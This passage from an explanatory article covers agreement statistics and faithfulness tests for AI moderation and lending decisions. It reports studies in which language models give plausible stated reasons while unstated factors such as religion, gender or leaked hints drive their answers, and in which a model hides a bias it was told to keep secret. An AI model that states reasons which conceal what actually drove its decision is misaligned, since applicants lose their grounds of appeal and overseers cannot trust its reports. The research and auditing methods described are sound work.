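Some of those matches would happen even if both deciders ignored the posts and guessed at their usual rates. The model removes 40% of posts and the reviewer 35%, so by chance they would both remove 0.40 × 0.35 = 14% and both keep 0.60 × 0.65 = 39%. Expected chance agreement is therefore 53%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining room for agreement that the two actually achieve. If *A* is observed agreement and *E* is expected agreement:

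κ = (*A* − *E*) / (1 − *E*) = (0.85 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.68

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance.

The figures so far don't take reasons into account. The reproduction rate does, because it is the share of the model's adverse decisions for which a blind reviewer reaches the same verdict and names the same main clause. Suppose the model removed 80 posts, the reviewer also removed 60 of them, and the two named the same main clause in 33 of those 60. The reproduction rate is then 33 of 80, or 41%, which is the share of removals the reviewer confirmed (75%) multiplied by the share of confirmed removals with the same main clause (55%). The platform could therefore truthfully advertise 85% agreement with human reviewers even though, for most people whose posts it removed, the reviewer reached a different verdict or named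 a different main clause.

The agreement rate also depends on whether reasons are compared by clause or by heading. If the platform grouped its ten clauses under four headings, and the two reasons fell under the same heading in 45 of the 60 joint removals, the rate would rise to 56% without any change in the decisions.

The model and the reviewer can also cite the same clause by chance. Suppose each cites harassment in 50% of the joint removals, slurs in 30% and threats in 20%. They would then match by chance 38% of the time (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04). Kappa for the clauses would be (0.55 − 0.38) / 0.62, or about 0.27, much lower than the 0.68 for verdicts.

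A sample of 80 removals leaves much uncertainty. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) builds on a simple method for confidence intervals that adds two successes and two failures to the data. This turns 33 of 80 into 35 of 84, or 41.7%. The standard error is √(0.417 × 0.583 / 84), or about 5.4 percentage points, and 1.96 standard errors either side gives a 95% interval of 31% to 52%. The platform can't tell from this test whether it reproduces a third of its reasons or half. It would need around 370 removals to narrow the interval to about five points either way.

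The interval accounts only for random variation in which posts were sampled, not for the possibility that another reviewer would have read the rule differently.

### Adding a second human reviewer

People might do no better than the model's 41%. To check, the platform can have a second reviewer decide the same posts without seeing the model's answers or the first reviewer's. If the second reviewer reproduces 56 of the first reviewer's 70 removals, citing the same clause each time, then people reach 80% and the model is far behind. If the second reviewer reproduces only 31, or 44%, then the model's decisions are about as reproducible as a person's, and the rule may be unclear or some cases may even have more than one correct answer.

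The reproduction rate depends on whose removals form the denominator. The same 33 matches are 41% of the model's 80 removals but 47% of the first reviewer's 70. A decider who removes more posts will tend to have a lower rate, because the reviewer's 70 removals could match at most 70 of the model's 80. The platform should therefore publish the reproduction rate calculated both ways, along with each decider's removal rate.

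Reviewers should record their answers before discussing them, because agreement measured afterwards would mostly reflect their ability to compromise. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which used social media comments to track harms from AI, two annotators worked independently and then settled their differences, and the published agreement figures predate that discussion.

Agreement between two people is a benchmark, but James cites research against treating it as a strict ceiling. A panel's majority answer is usually steadier than any one member's, so a good model could agree with the majority more often than the members agree with each other. James also distinguishes reliability, or consistency between reviewers, from validity, or whether they are measuring the right thing. Two hurried loan officers who both forget the 36-month limit in clause (c) will agree with each other and both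 be wrong.

### Other measures of agreement

Gwet's AC1 has the same formula as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two possible verdicts, *E* = 2*m*(1 − *m*), where *m* is the average of the two removal rates. In the example, *m* is 37.5%, so *E* is 0.47 and AC1 is 0.72. With more than two categories, *E* is the sum of *m*(1 − *m*) over all categories, divided by the number of categories minus one.

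Statisticians disagree about which estimate is better. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023), Gwet objects that kappa estimates chance agreement as if every rating were a guess. Kraemer and colleagues reply that reliable measurement really is difficult when nearly all the cases are alike.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori (2024), in *K-Alpha Calculator*, give the basic formula as:

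α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement in the example is 30/200, or 0.15. Expected disagreement is the probability that two verdicts drawn at random from all 400 (150 removals and 250 keeps) differ, which is 2 × 150 × 250 / (400 × 399), or 0.47, so alpha is 0.68. Alpha matches kappa to two decimal places here because the model and the reviewer remove posts at similar rates. Kappa uses each decider's own rates and alpha pools them, so the two can differ even for two annotators with complete data, where James calls them equivalent.

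Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of reviewers, missing answers, and partial credit for near misses. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used it to measure agreement between pairs of annotators who marked the words that made a sentence ungrammatical or gave it a positive or negative tone. Alpha was 0.64 for one of these tasks and 0.84 for the other.

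Verbal grades for these numbers are not much help. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* quotes the best-known scale, by Landis and Koch, who admitted it was arbitrary. On that scale, a kappa of 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". Krippendorff's guidance, as Marzi and colleagues report it, is that an alpha of 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions. The example's 0.68 is therefore "substantial" by the first standard but enough only for tentative conclusions by the second. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the Landis and Koch scale is inappropriate for AC1.

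When deciders can each give several reasons, the Jaccard index measures how much their lists overlap. It is the number of reasons on both lists divided by the number on either list. If the model cites clauses {1, 3, 4} and the reviewer cites {1, 4, 9}, they share two of the four clauses cited, so the index is 0.5. The index ignores the order of the reasons and doesn't correct for chance, although it can supply the partial credit in Krippendorff's alpha. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) also discusses MASI, which reduces the Jaccard score when neither list contains the other. This stricter score suits the example because the model cited a slur (clause 3) that the reviewer didn't find, and missed private information (clause 9) that the reviewer did find.

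### Rare violations

Most posts on a real platform break no rule. Suppose that in another sample of 200, the model and the reviewer both keep 188 posts, both remove 2, and each removes 5 that the other keeps. Percent agreement is 95% and AC1 is also 0.95, but kappa is only 0.26. The reproduction rate can't exceed 2 of 7, or 29%, even if the model and the reviewer cite the same clause for both posts they agree to remove.

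Researchers call the combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, which can be extreme in small samples. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two questions, although the two raters agreed on 13 of 14 models on one and all 14 on the other. If both raters give every item the same score, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so a kappa of zero in that case doesn't measure how well they agree.

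The data in *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) suggest more caution about AC1 than the paper's conclusion, which is that researchers might always do well to use it. Three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether they had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88. But the evaluators chose "community" 4, 0 and 6 times, so they hardly agreed on the rare category. On another question, about trial design, AC1 was 0.78 even though Zec and colleagues say the evaluators lacked the expertise to recognise the less common designs.

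Menzner and Leidner's simulations support the same conclusion. When simulated annotators applied each label at random 20% of the time, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a version of kappa was close to zero. A platform that relied on AC1 alone would badly misjudge whether its model recognises rare violations.

Plain accuracy can hide the same problem. Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026), in *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, tested models on one moderation criterion at a time. On posts from one dataset, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 98% of the time about whether a post gave usable instructions for causing harm, yet it found only 20% of the posts that did. (The correct labels came from another model's scores, which people checked on a sample.)

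The reproduction rate largely avoids this problem because it leaves out posts that both deciders kept. But it needs enough removals in the sample, so a platform that removes 1% of posts should sample removed and kept posts separately. To calculate percent agreement or kappa for the whole platform, it must then weight the two groups by their true shares of all posts.

### Long lists of reasons

A long list of possible reasons inflates agreement if the calculation counts every reason that both deciders leave out as a match. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators labelled bias in news sentences, choosing from 31 types. For one sentence, two annotators had no label in common, but each had chosen only two, so they "agreed" on 27 of the 31 types, or 87%. Across all four sentences, raw agreement was 91%. It fell to 76% after Menzner and Leidner removed the 20 types that nobody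 had used.

Counting shared omissions as agreement makes sense if reviewers checked every item, as an aircraft engineer might with a list of defects. It makes less sense for a moderator who stops at the first clause that fits.

Chance agreement also becomes more likely as answers cite more clauses. If the model and the reviewer each pick four of the platform's ten clauses at random, they will share at least one 93% of the time. If each picks one, they will match 10% of the time. A model could therefore get a very high reproduction rate by citing many clauses if any shared clause counted, so the rate compares only main clauses.

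### Samples made up only of appeals

Appeals are a convenient source of cases because someone is already reviewing them, but the people who appeal are not a random sample. Suppose a model removes posts by 80 people, 20 of them appeal, and the reviewer reaches the model's reason in 4 of those 20 cases and in 29 of the other 60. The agreement rate is 20% among appeals but 41% across all removals.

The bias could also run the other way, because people who receive a wrong but convincing reason may not appeal, so the worst explanations would never reach a reviewer. Appeals against removals don't include posts the model kept, so they can't show which posts it should have removed. The reviewer also knows the original verdict in every case.

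The choice of cases sometimes causes similar trouble. Mihaila and colleagues tested explanations only on sentences the model classified correctly. That was reasonable for their purpose, but people handling appeals also need to know about the model's mistakes.

### Using a language model to match reasons

If the deciders write their reasons in free text, someone has to judge whether "targets a named user with insults" and "personal abuse" are the same reason. A language model can do this cheaply. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) used one to check whether rationales were well grounded, and estimated the cost at $0.017 per rationale, compared with $0.60 for three people.

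The judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Suppose it recognises 90% of true matches (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 70% of mismatches (its specificity). Of the 60 joint removals, 33 truly match and 27 do not, so the judge would find about 38 matches (0.9 × 33 + 0.3 × 27). The reproduction rate would then appear to be 47%, not 41%. Lee and colleagues show how to undo this bias:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

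With a reported share of 63%, this gives (0.63 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1), or 55%, which is the correct figure. People have to label some of the pairs to estimate the two error rates, and the confidence interval also has to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

The correction can fail badly if the judge's error rates change from one comparison to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) examined a judge that marked two models' answers to biology questions. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, where 0 means no ability to tell right from wrong and 1 means a perfect judge. Using the judge's error rates on one model's answers to correct both models' scores can reverse which model appears better. A platform that compares its model with a second human reviewer should therefore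 measure the judge's errors separately for model–human pairs and human–human pairs.

Judges can also be too strict. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, the judge and the human majority disagreed 42 times, and in 33 of those the judge rejected a rationale that most people had accepted.

Judges seem to agree with people more on narrow questions than on broad ones. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) compared three judges with human annotators on reasoning about human rights cases. The judges matched people 96–98% of the time on whether a reasoning step was present, but their quality scores correlated only weakly with the human average (0.16 to 0.33). *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) found mostly fair agreement at best between judges and a legal expert on whether a rationale was sufficient, but the estimates were unreliable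 because the sample had only 30 documents.

It is also hard to keep a language model blind to who wrote each reason. The platform could remove the names from two reasons before asking the model whether they match, but Desai and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 could tell with 94% accuracy whether a person or an AI had written a text. Most of those texts were much longer than a moderator's note, so the risk may be smaller here. The platform can avoid the problem by having both deciders choose clause numbers from a list, which a spreadsheet can then match.

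## Whether the stated reason is what produced the decision

A blind reviewer can confirm that the rule and the file support a stated reason even when something else produced the model's decision. The actual cause may also be something the rule doesn't allow as a ground, and an accurate letter would then give a reason that no reader of the rule would accept.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, give an example of a plausible reason that didn't make the difference. They had seven language models act as loan officers on synthetic applications, two of which differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude Sonnet 4 refused one and approved the other, but never cited religion in its reasoning. It discussed the same debt-to-income ratio both times, treating it as a decisive problem in one case and as outweighed by the applicant's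 creditworthiness in the other.

If that ratio were above a published limit, a blind reviewer would also refuse and cite the ratio. The reason would be reproducible, but it wouldn't explain why the model treated the two applicants differently. One such pair proves little, since a language model can answer the same question differently twice. Stronger evidence comes from 2,500 applications, across which the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the verdict flipped.

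The same experiments suggest that an application's tone could be a faithful but unacceptable reason for refusal. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 approved formally worded applications 3.3 and 4.4 percentage points more often than informal ones. If an applicant was refused because of tone, a faithful letter would read "refused because your application was too informal". None of the invented lender's three clauses mentions tone, so no reviewer applying them would reach that reason. The applicant would have a strong ground of appeal, but a letter that cited a debt ratio of 45% instead would hide it from them.

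Faithfulness therefore needs its own test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Jacovi and Goldberg's argument that such a test has to compare the explanation with what the model does when something changes, rather than rely only on whether the explanation seems plausible to a reader. What to change depends on where the stated reasons come from. Most come from attribution methods, which score the input factors, or from a language model that writes them as text.

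### Scores for input factors

An attribution method gives each feature of a case a number for how far it pushed the model's output up or down. LIME gets these numbers from its simple local formula. One common version of SHAP starts from a reference applicant, switches the features to the real applicant's values one at a time, and records how much each switch changes the score. It then averages each feature's changes over every possible order of switching. The lender can then state the highest-scoring features as its reasons, and some researchers have proposed choosing the reasons for US credit notices this way.

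The choice of explanation method can change the stated reason. Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, trained a model on a public dataset of 32,581 loan applications and ranked its features using SHAP and LIME, averaging over a sample of applicants. The two top-ten lists shared eight features, but the order of those eight correlated only weakly (0.43, which could easily be chance with eight items). LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP.

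Even accurate scores can obscure a fact the applicant needs to know. In Pratama and Tseng's model, a previous default ranked sixteenth of 17 features. The model relied instead on the loan grade, an internal rating that already reflects the applicant's credit record. A letter citing "low loan grade" would describe the model correctly, but a reviewer applying the invented lender's rule would cite the default under clause (c). The applicant would need to know about the default to dispute it.

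### Three measures of faithfulness

Researchers have proposed many formulas for measuring how well an explanation matches a model, and three of them use the same notation. Let *x* be the applicant's file and *s*(*x*) the model's score for the decision it made, where a higher score means stronger support for that decision, such as refusal. An explanation is either a list *φ* of attributions, one per feature, or a set *R* of features that mattered.

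**Infidelity** measures how well the attributions predict changes in the score. A tester subtracts a random change *I* from the file and compares the predicted change in the score with the real one:

infidelity = average of (*φ* · *I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])²

The term *φ* · *I* multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Lower infidelity is better.

**Sufficiency** measures how much of the score is lost when the model sees only the named features:

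sufficiency = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with only *R* kept)

Lower is better here too, despite the name, because a small loss means that the named features were nearly enough to produce the decision.

**Comprehensiveness** measures how much of the score is lost when the tester deletes the named features and keeps the rest:

comprehensiveness = *s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* with *R* deleted)

Higher is better, because a large loss means that the decision depended on those features.

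Sufficiency and comprehensiveness can give opposite answers about a true reason. Suppose a model follows the lender's rule exactly, scoring 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, and an applicant has debts at 45% of income and a credit history of 19 months. The refusal letter gives only the debts as the reason. If the tester keeps the debt figure and fills in the rest from a sound application, the model still refuses, so sufficiency is 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result. If the tester replaces the debt figure and keeps the rest, the model still refuses because of the short history, so comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, which here is the worst possible result.

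Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the conflict is general. For each pair of these three measures, there are two explanations of the same output that the measures rank in opposite orders. Their proof uses an invented model with four features and a score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations give the features these attributions:

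| Explanation | Attributions | Top two features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Explanation A has zero infidelity because the test removes one feature at a time and A predicts each drop in score exactly. But A has the worst sufficiency, because the score is only 1 when just features 1 and 2 are present. C has the best comprehensiveness because deleting features 3 and 4 leaves only features 1 and 2, which score 1. B has the best sufficiency because features 2 and 3 alone still score 7. A developer could call any of the three the most faithful by choosing the measure. The model isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers its score. The proof shows only that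 such conflicts are possible, not how often they arise in real lending models.

Shanklin and colleagues attribute the conflict to ambiguity in the explanations. "Refused because of features 1 and 2" might mean that those features were enough for a refusal, or that the model would not have refused without them. The researchers rewrite eight published measures in a common form and find that all eight test a claim against the model's scores on altered inputs. The measures differ in which alterations they use, which response counts as support for the explanation, and how they combine the results. On this view, faithfulness is a single, only partly specified requirement, and anyone who uses a measure has to justify it by the explanation's purpose.

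An appeal under a published rule could sensibly apply one of the measures to each clause in the letter and another to the full list. Each clause should be sufficient alone, because each is supposed to justify a refusal. The full list should be comprehensive, so that an applicant who disproves every clause can expect approval. In the example above, a letter that named both the debts and the short history would pass both tests.

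The tester still has to decide what "deleting" a feature means, because the model never receives a loan file without a debt figure. The result can depend on whether the tester replaces the figure with a typical value, an excellent one or one that barely qualifies. Shanklin and colleagues favour values close to the approval line for credit notices, because applicants should learn from the notice where they fell short.

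### Turning scores into sentences

Applicants can't do much with a list of attributions, so some developers have a language model turn the list into a written explanation. Pratama and Tseng built such a system with a small, 2.7-billion-parameter model. They gave the model the top four factors for each applicant and told it to describe how those factors affected the risk.

They then audited one case closely. A 34-year-old renter earning $92,000 a year had asked to borrow $92,000 for a venture, and the credit model put the probability of default at 94%. The size of the loan had raised the risk by far the most, but the language model's written explanation didn't mention it. The explanation instead gave the applicant's age, income and venture plans as reasons for the high risk, though the attributions scored all three as lowering it. Age wasn't among the four factors supplied. Pratama and Tseng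 suspect that the language model's general associations about credit, such as that ventures are risky, overrode the figures it was given.

This is a single case from a small model, so it can't establish a failure rate, and a larger model may well do better. Either way, simple software can check that the developer supplied every factor in the text, that each direction matches, and that the text includes the biggest factor. If a check fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead. These checks compare the text only with the attributions, so they can't correct attributions that misdescribe the credit model.

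### Changing the input

Some language models both make the decision and write the reason for it. Testers can check that reason by changing the input and seeing whether the decision and the explanation change together. Suppose a model refuses an applicant under clause (a) because debts are 45% of income. A tester lowers the figure to 38%, which satisfies clause (a), and runs the model again with everything else unchanged. If the model now approves, the debt figure affected the decision, as the original reason implied. If it refuses and cites the 19-month credit history instead, the applicant probably failed both clauses. If it refuses and still cites clause (a), the new reason is false, which casts doubt on the original one.

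Testers can also add something that ought to make no difference. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) describes a widely used version that Atanasova and colleagues published in 2023, in which the tester inserts a random adjective before a noun or an adverb before a verb. If the prediction changes and the explanation of the new prediction doesn't mention the inserted word, the test counts that explanation as unfaithful.

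*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the same test and reports two rates, which can differ widely. Suppose a tester inserts a word into each of 1,000 cases, the prediction changes in 200, and the explanation omits the word in 60 of those. The explanation is unfaithful in 30% of the cases where the prediction changed but only 6% of all cases. The 6% is not reassuring, because its denominator includes the 800 cases where the prediction didn't change, and those don't show whether the explanation is faithful.

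Random adjectives are a poor imitation of what varies between real applicants, and an explanation can repeat a word without giving it any role in the decision. The loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues deal with both problems:

1. A language model reads 30 sample cases and suggests features that might sway a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
2. For each feature, it writes two versions of many applications, one that adds or strengthens the feature and one that removes or weakens it.
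3. The tested model decides both versions. The feature counts as an influence if significantly more verdicts flip in one direction than in the other.
4. The researchers report the influence as unstated if the model's reasoning cited it as a justification in no more than 30% of the flipped cases.

On loans, five of the seven models favoured women by 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points, usually without including this in their stated reasons, and three favoured applicants with better English. Across the loan, hiring and university admissions tasks, every model had at least one influence missing from its stated reasons. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to have a particular bias and hide it, the method found 85% of these biases. When the model stated its bias openly, the method never flagged it as hidden.

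The individual estimates are less certain than the overall pattern. A third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. Rewriting an application to change one feature can accidentally change others, and the researchers discarded 42% of candidate features for this reason. An unstated influence might also be legitimate, so a person needs to judge each finding against the rule.

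### What models leave out

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and the person affected usually sees only the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) compared the reasoning with the answers. Young gave 12 open-weight models (which anyone can download) 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a supposedly leaked answer. He then examined 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

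| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The visible answer omitted the hint in about two thirds of cases. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 20% to 95% across models. Models most often acknowledged following a professor, which they mentioned in both the reasoning and the answer in 59% of cases. They mentioned the leaked or unauthorised information only in the reasoning in 63% of cases. That is worrying for appeals, because an applicant would most want to know about an improper influence.

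Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, and some keywords, such as "source" and "pattern", could appear by accident. Some models may also have chosen the hinted answer without needing the hint. A companion paper, *Lie to Me* (2026), used a language model to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint in almost the same set of cases. It found acknowledgement in 69.7% of them, compared with 88% by keyword. The exact rates depend heavily on the method, but the gap between reasoning and answer is too large for the method to explain. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest acknowledgement rate in *Lie to Me*, at 89.9%, yet in Young's data it usually left the hint out of its answer. If a lender kept the full reasoning, an auditor would have much more evidence than the refusal letter provides.

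A model's reasoning is less informative when the influence comes from a document. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about contested questions, such as whether a county should resettle refugees. They included a cue to the user's views, either in the user's message or in a file the model had retrieved. The cue either stated the preference or left the model to infer it from material such as emails and browsing history. All 15 models less often recorded a decision to tailor the answer when the cue came from a file, and when they had to infer the preference. Answers that followed the preference with no such record were 3 to 21 percentage points more common when the cue was in a file than when it was in the user's message.

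Asking for better records didn't reliably help. When Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute each piece of information to its source, the gap in omissions between files and messages narrowed for seven models and widened for four. In four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models omitted more of what came from messages. The models were answering questions of opinion, so the rates may not carry over to lending. But a model that reads bank statements could infer an applicant's religion from regular donations, and this evidence suggests its reasoning might well not mention that inference.

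### Evidence that explanations are informative

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, object that tests like these look only for failures. Hints catch fewer models as models improve, and random insertions can produce incoherent cases. They ask instead whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. A model classifies a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Other models then predict its answer to a similar case that differs in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

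gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped slightly more than those from a different model that had given the same answer, which suggests that its explanations contain some information about how it decides.

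However, about 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, left all five predictors wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should carry straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to carry straight on, citing a principle against active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men. A reviewer who applied a rule against active measures would have reached the first decision for the same stated reason, and would have had no cause for suspicion without seeing the second case.

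These results are compatible with the evidence of omissions. An explanation that cites the debt ratio may correctly predict most of a model's loan decisions, even if the model also favours some religions by a few percentage points. That explanation is useful to the average applicant but wrong for the few whose decision depended on religion, and applicants can't tell from the letter which group they are in.

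### Good explanations of wrong verdicts

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) shows that a reviewer who can't run these tests achieves little by checking that the explanation supports the verdict. Twelve language models acted as judges, comparing pairs of responses to the same instruction on criteria such as relevance and truthfulness. Each judge chose the better response or declared a tie, and in some runs also wrote a rationale. The benchmark has 2,205 pairs in seven languages, each with human verdicts and reasons.

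Human annotators read 390 of the judges' rationales, in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the instruction or the responses, and tried to identify the verdict each one expressed. Where the judge's verdict was wrong, they identified that wrong verdict from 87% of the rationales and the correct one from only 2%. For most of the rest, they couldn't tell. An explanation can therefore support its verdict well even when the verdict is wrong.

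"Wrong" here means different from the label of one human annotator, whose work someone else then reviewed. On a matter of taste, such as which response sounds more natural, the judge's verdict may have been reasonable. The verdict might also have been easy to infer from the rationales only because they included it explicitly. To test this, Mikhailov and colleagues hid explicit statements of preference and had software infer the verdict from the remaining text. The software still inferred the judge's wrong verdict from 59% of the rationales and the human annotator's verdict from 22.5%.

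Comparing the rationales with human reasons was more revealing. By an automated measure, rationales for wrong verdicts covered 21–23% of the human annotator's reasoning, compared with 36–39% for correct verdicts. This gives some support for having a blind reviewer write down reasons instead of judging whether the model's reasons make sense. A second language model is a weaker substitute for that reviewer, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. When one of the five best judges was wrong, another of the five was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with an overall error rate of 38%.

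## When a published rule allows more than one answer or reason

A blind reviewer and a model can give different reasons without either making a mistake. A clause may be too vague to settle the case. The company may apply a more detailed working rule that the public never sees. Or several clauses may each justify the verdict, and the reviewer and the model may pick different ones. All three situations lower the reproduction rate but need different remedies. A second blind reviewer helps tell them apart.

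| Cause | What two blind reviewers tend to do | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Vague clause | Disagree with each other as well as with the model | Clarify the clause, or admit that it leaves a choice |
| Unpublished working rule | Agree with each other but not with the model, until they see the internal guidance | Publish the guidance or stop using it |
| Several sufficient clauses | Reach the same verdict and list the same clauses, but may name different main ones | Cite every clause that applies |

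### Vague clauses

Suppose clause 4 of the platform's rules bans "harassment" without defining it, and a user replies "clown" to the same politician 12 times in a day. One reviewer removes the replies and another keeps them, and neither can point to words in the clause that prove the other wrong.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, measure this kind of ambiguity by having people apply a policy to cases. Each rater says whether the policy permits the case and, separately, whether it prohibits it. The two answers combine into a score of 1 for permitted, 0 for prohibited, or 0.5 if the rater can't say clearly either way. If *m* is the average score across raters:

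disagreement = 4*m*(1 − *m*)

Disagreement is 0 when everyone gives the same definite answer and 1 when the pooled answers split evenly. If seven of ten reviewers would permit the "clown" replies and three would prohibit them, disagreement is 4 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.84. The policy's ambiguity score is the average disagreement over all cases.

A case can score 1 because all ten reviewers are undecided, or because five are sure that the policy permits the replies and five are sure that it prohibits them. A platform that only asked its reviewers whether they found the clause clear would miss this disagreement, because all ten would say yes.

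Asking a language model how ambiguous a text looks is a poor way to predict how much people will disagree when applying it. Dong and colleagues wrote 20 campus speech policies and had American adults apply them to 20 real controversies, with 30 raters per policy. A model's direct ratings of the policies were only weakly related to how much people disagreed. Simulated raters who applied the policies to cases did better, but the rank correlation was still a moderate 0.48, and the study covered only campus speech. The human raters were deliberately chosen to include Democrats, Republicans and independents. Raters who bend a clear rule to suit their politics would also increase measured disagreement, so high disagreement doesn't prove that the wording is at fault.

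Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, offer more direct evidence that wording matters. The three researchers and 13 language models classified texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written instructions without discussing hard cases. Krippendorff's alpha among the three people ranged from −0.02 for spotting emotive rhetoric to 0.87 for spotting negative campaigning. The same texts were difficult for the models and the people. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, models matched one person 89% of the time when the other two agreed, but only 66% of the time when those two disagreed. A mismatch with one reviewer is therefore weak evidence that the model is wrong.

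Nakamura and colleagues then rewrote the instructions for one task with clearer definitions, explicit inclusions and exclusions, and guidance on mixed cases. Agreement among the three people (alpha) rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. These three had written the new instructions and had already classified the same texts once, so staff who are only given a new rulebook would probably improve less. Most of the newer models also agreed more with the people, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions.

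### Working rules that nobody publishes

Companies often write detailed rules for their staff rather than for the public. According to *CoPE* (2025), which describes a small model for labelling content, large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion. Policy teams give them exacting codes that cover a growing number of edge cases and often include instructions on when to escalate. Developers then train models to predict those reviewers' decisions. If the public rule is shorter than the internal code, the reviewers and the model apply a different standard from the one users read.

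Suppose the invented lender tells its staff to restart the 24-month count in clause (b) after any six-month gap in borrowing, and its model has learned to do the same. An applicant with nine years of credit history and such a gap last year gets a refusal citing clause (b). A blind reviewer who has only the published rule counts nine years and approves the application.

The lender can detect this by running the blind test twice, once with the published rule and once with the internal guidance. If the reproduction rate is 40% with the published rule and 85% with the guidance, the model is mostly following instructions that applicants had no way of knowing. If the rate is low both times, the model may be wrong. This comparison works only for written guidance. Moderators also pick up habits from colleagues, which a company can't hand to an outside reviewer.

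A platform may have good reasons to keep some guidance private, since spammers would read it too. But a person appealing a decision has to argue about the standard that decided the case, which is hard to do when only insiders can reproduce the reason.

### Several clauses that each justify the refusal

An applicant's file shows debt payments of 45% of income and 20 months of credit history, so she fails clauses (a) and (b), but the lender's notice lists only the debt. She proves that the true figure is 38%, but the lender refuses her again because her history is too short. If the notice had also listed her short credit history, she could have waited four months and applied again.

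Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives a version of this problem based on real American rules. A family applying for public housing has more than $100,000 in assets and owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone bars admission. A language model, Gemma-4-12B, explained the refusal by citing the asset limit and the correct regulation. A family that spent down its assets and reapplied would be refused again because of the home.

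Each independent ground for refusal can be treated as a set of facts that is enough on its own to justify refusal. An explanation can help only if it cites at least one fact from every set. The applicant's sets are {debt ratio} and {credit history}, so a notice that cites only the debt ratio misses the second. Citing a single ground is enough only if that ground shares a fact with every other ground.

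Arunkumar V writes about recourse, where a person changes the facts and applies again. The same reasoning applies to someone who corrects the record on appeal, except that an appeal can also involve facts the person can't change. An applicant can't change her date of birth, for example, but she can point out that the lender recorded it wrongly. A notice meant for appeals should therefore include grounds that a notice meant for recourse might leave out.

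Arunkumar V encoded seven rule systems, three for US benefits and four for software access. In six of them, 95–100% of refusals with at least two independent grounds had no single ground that was enough to cite. The exception was modelled on GitHub permissions, where the grounds shared a fact about the user's role. Arunkumar V treated every combination of facts as equally likely, so the percentages don't show how often real applicants fail on several grounds at once.

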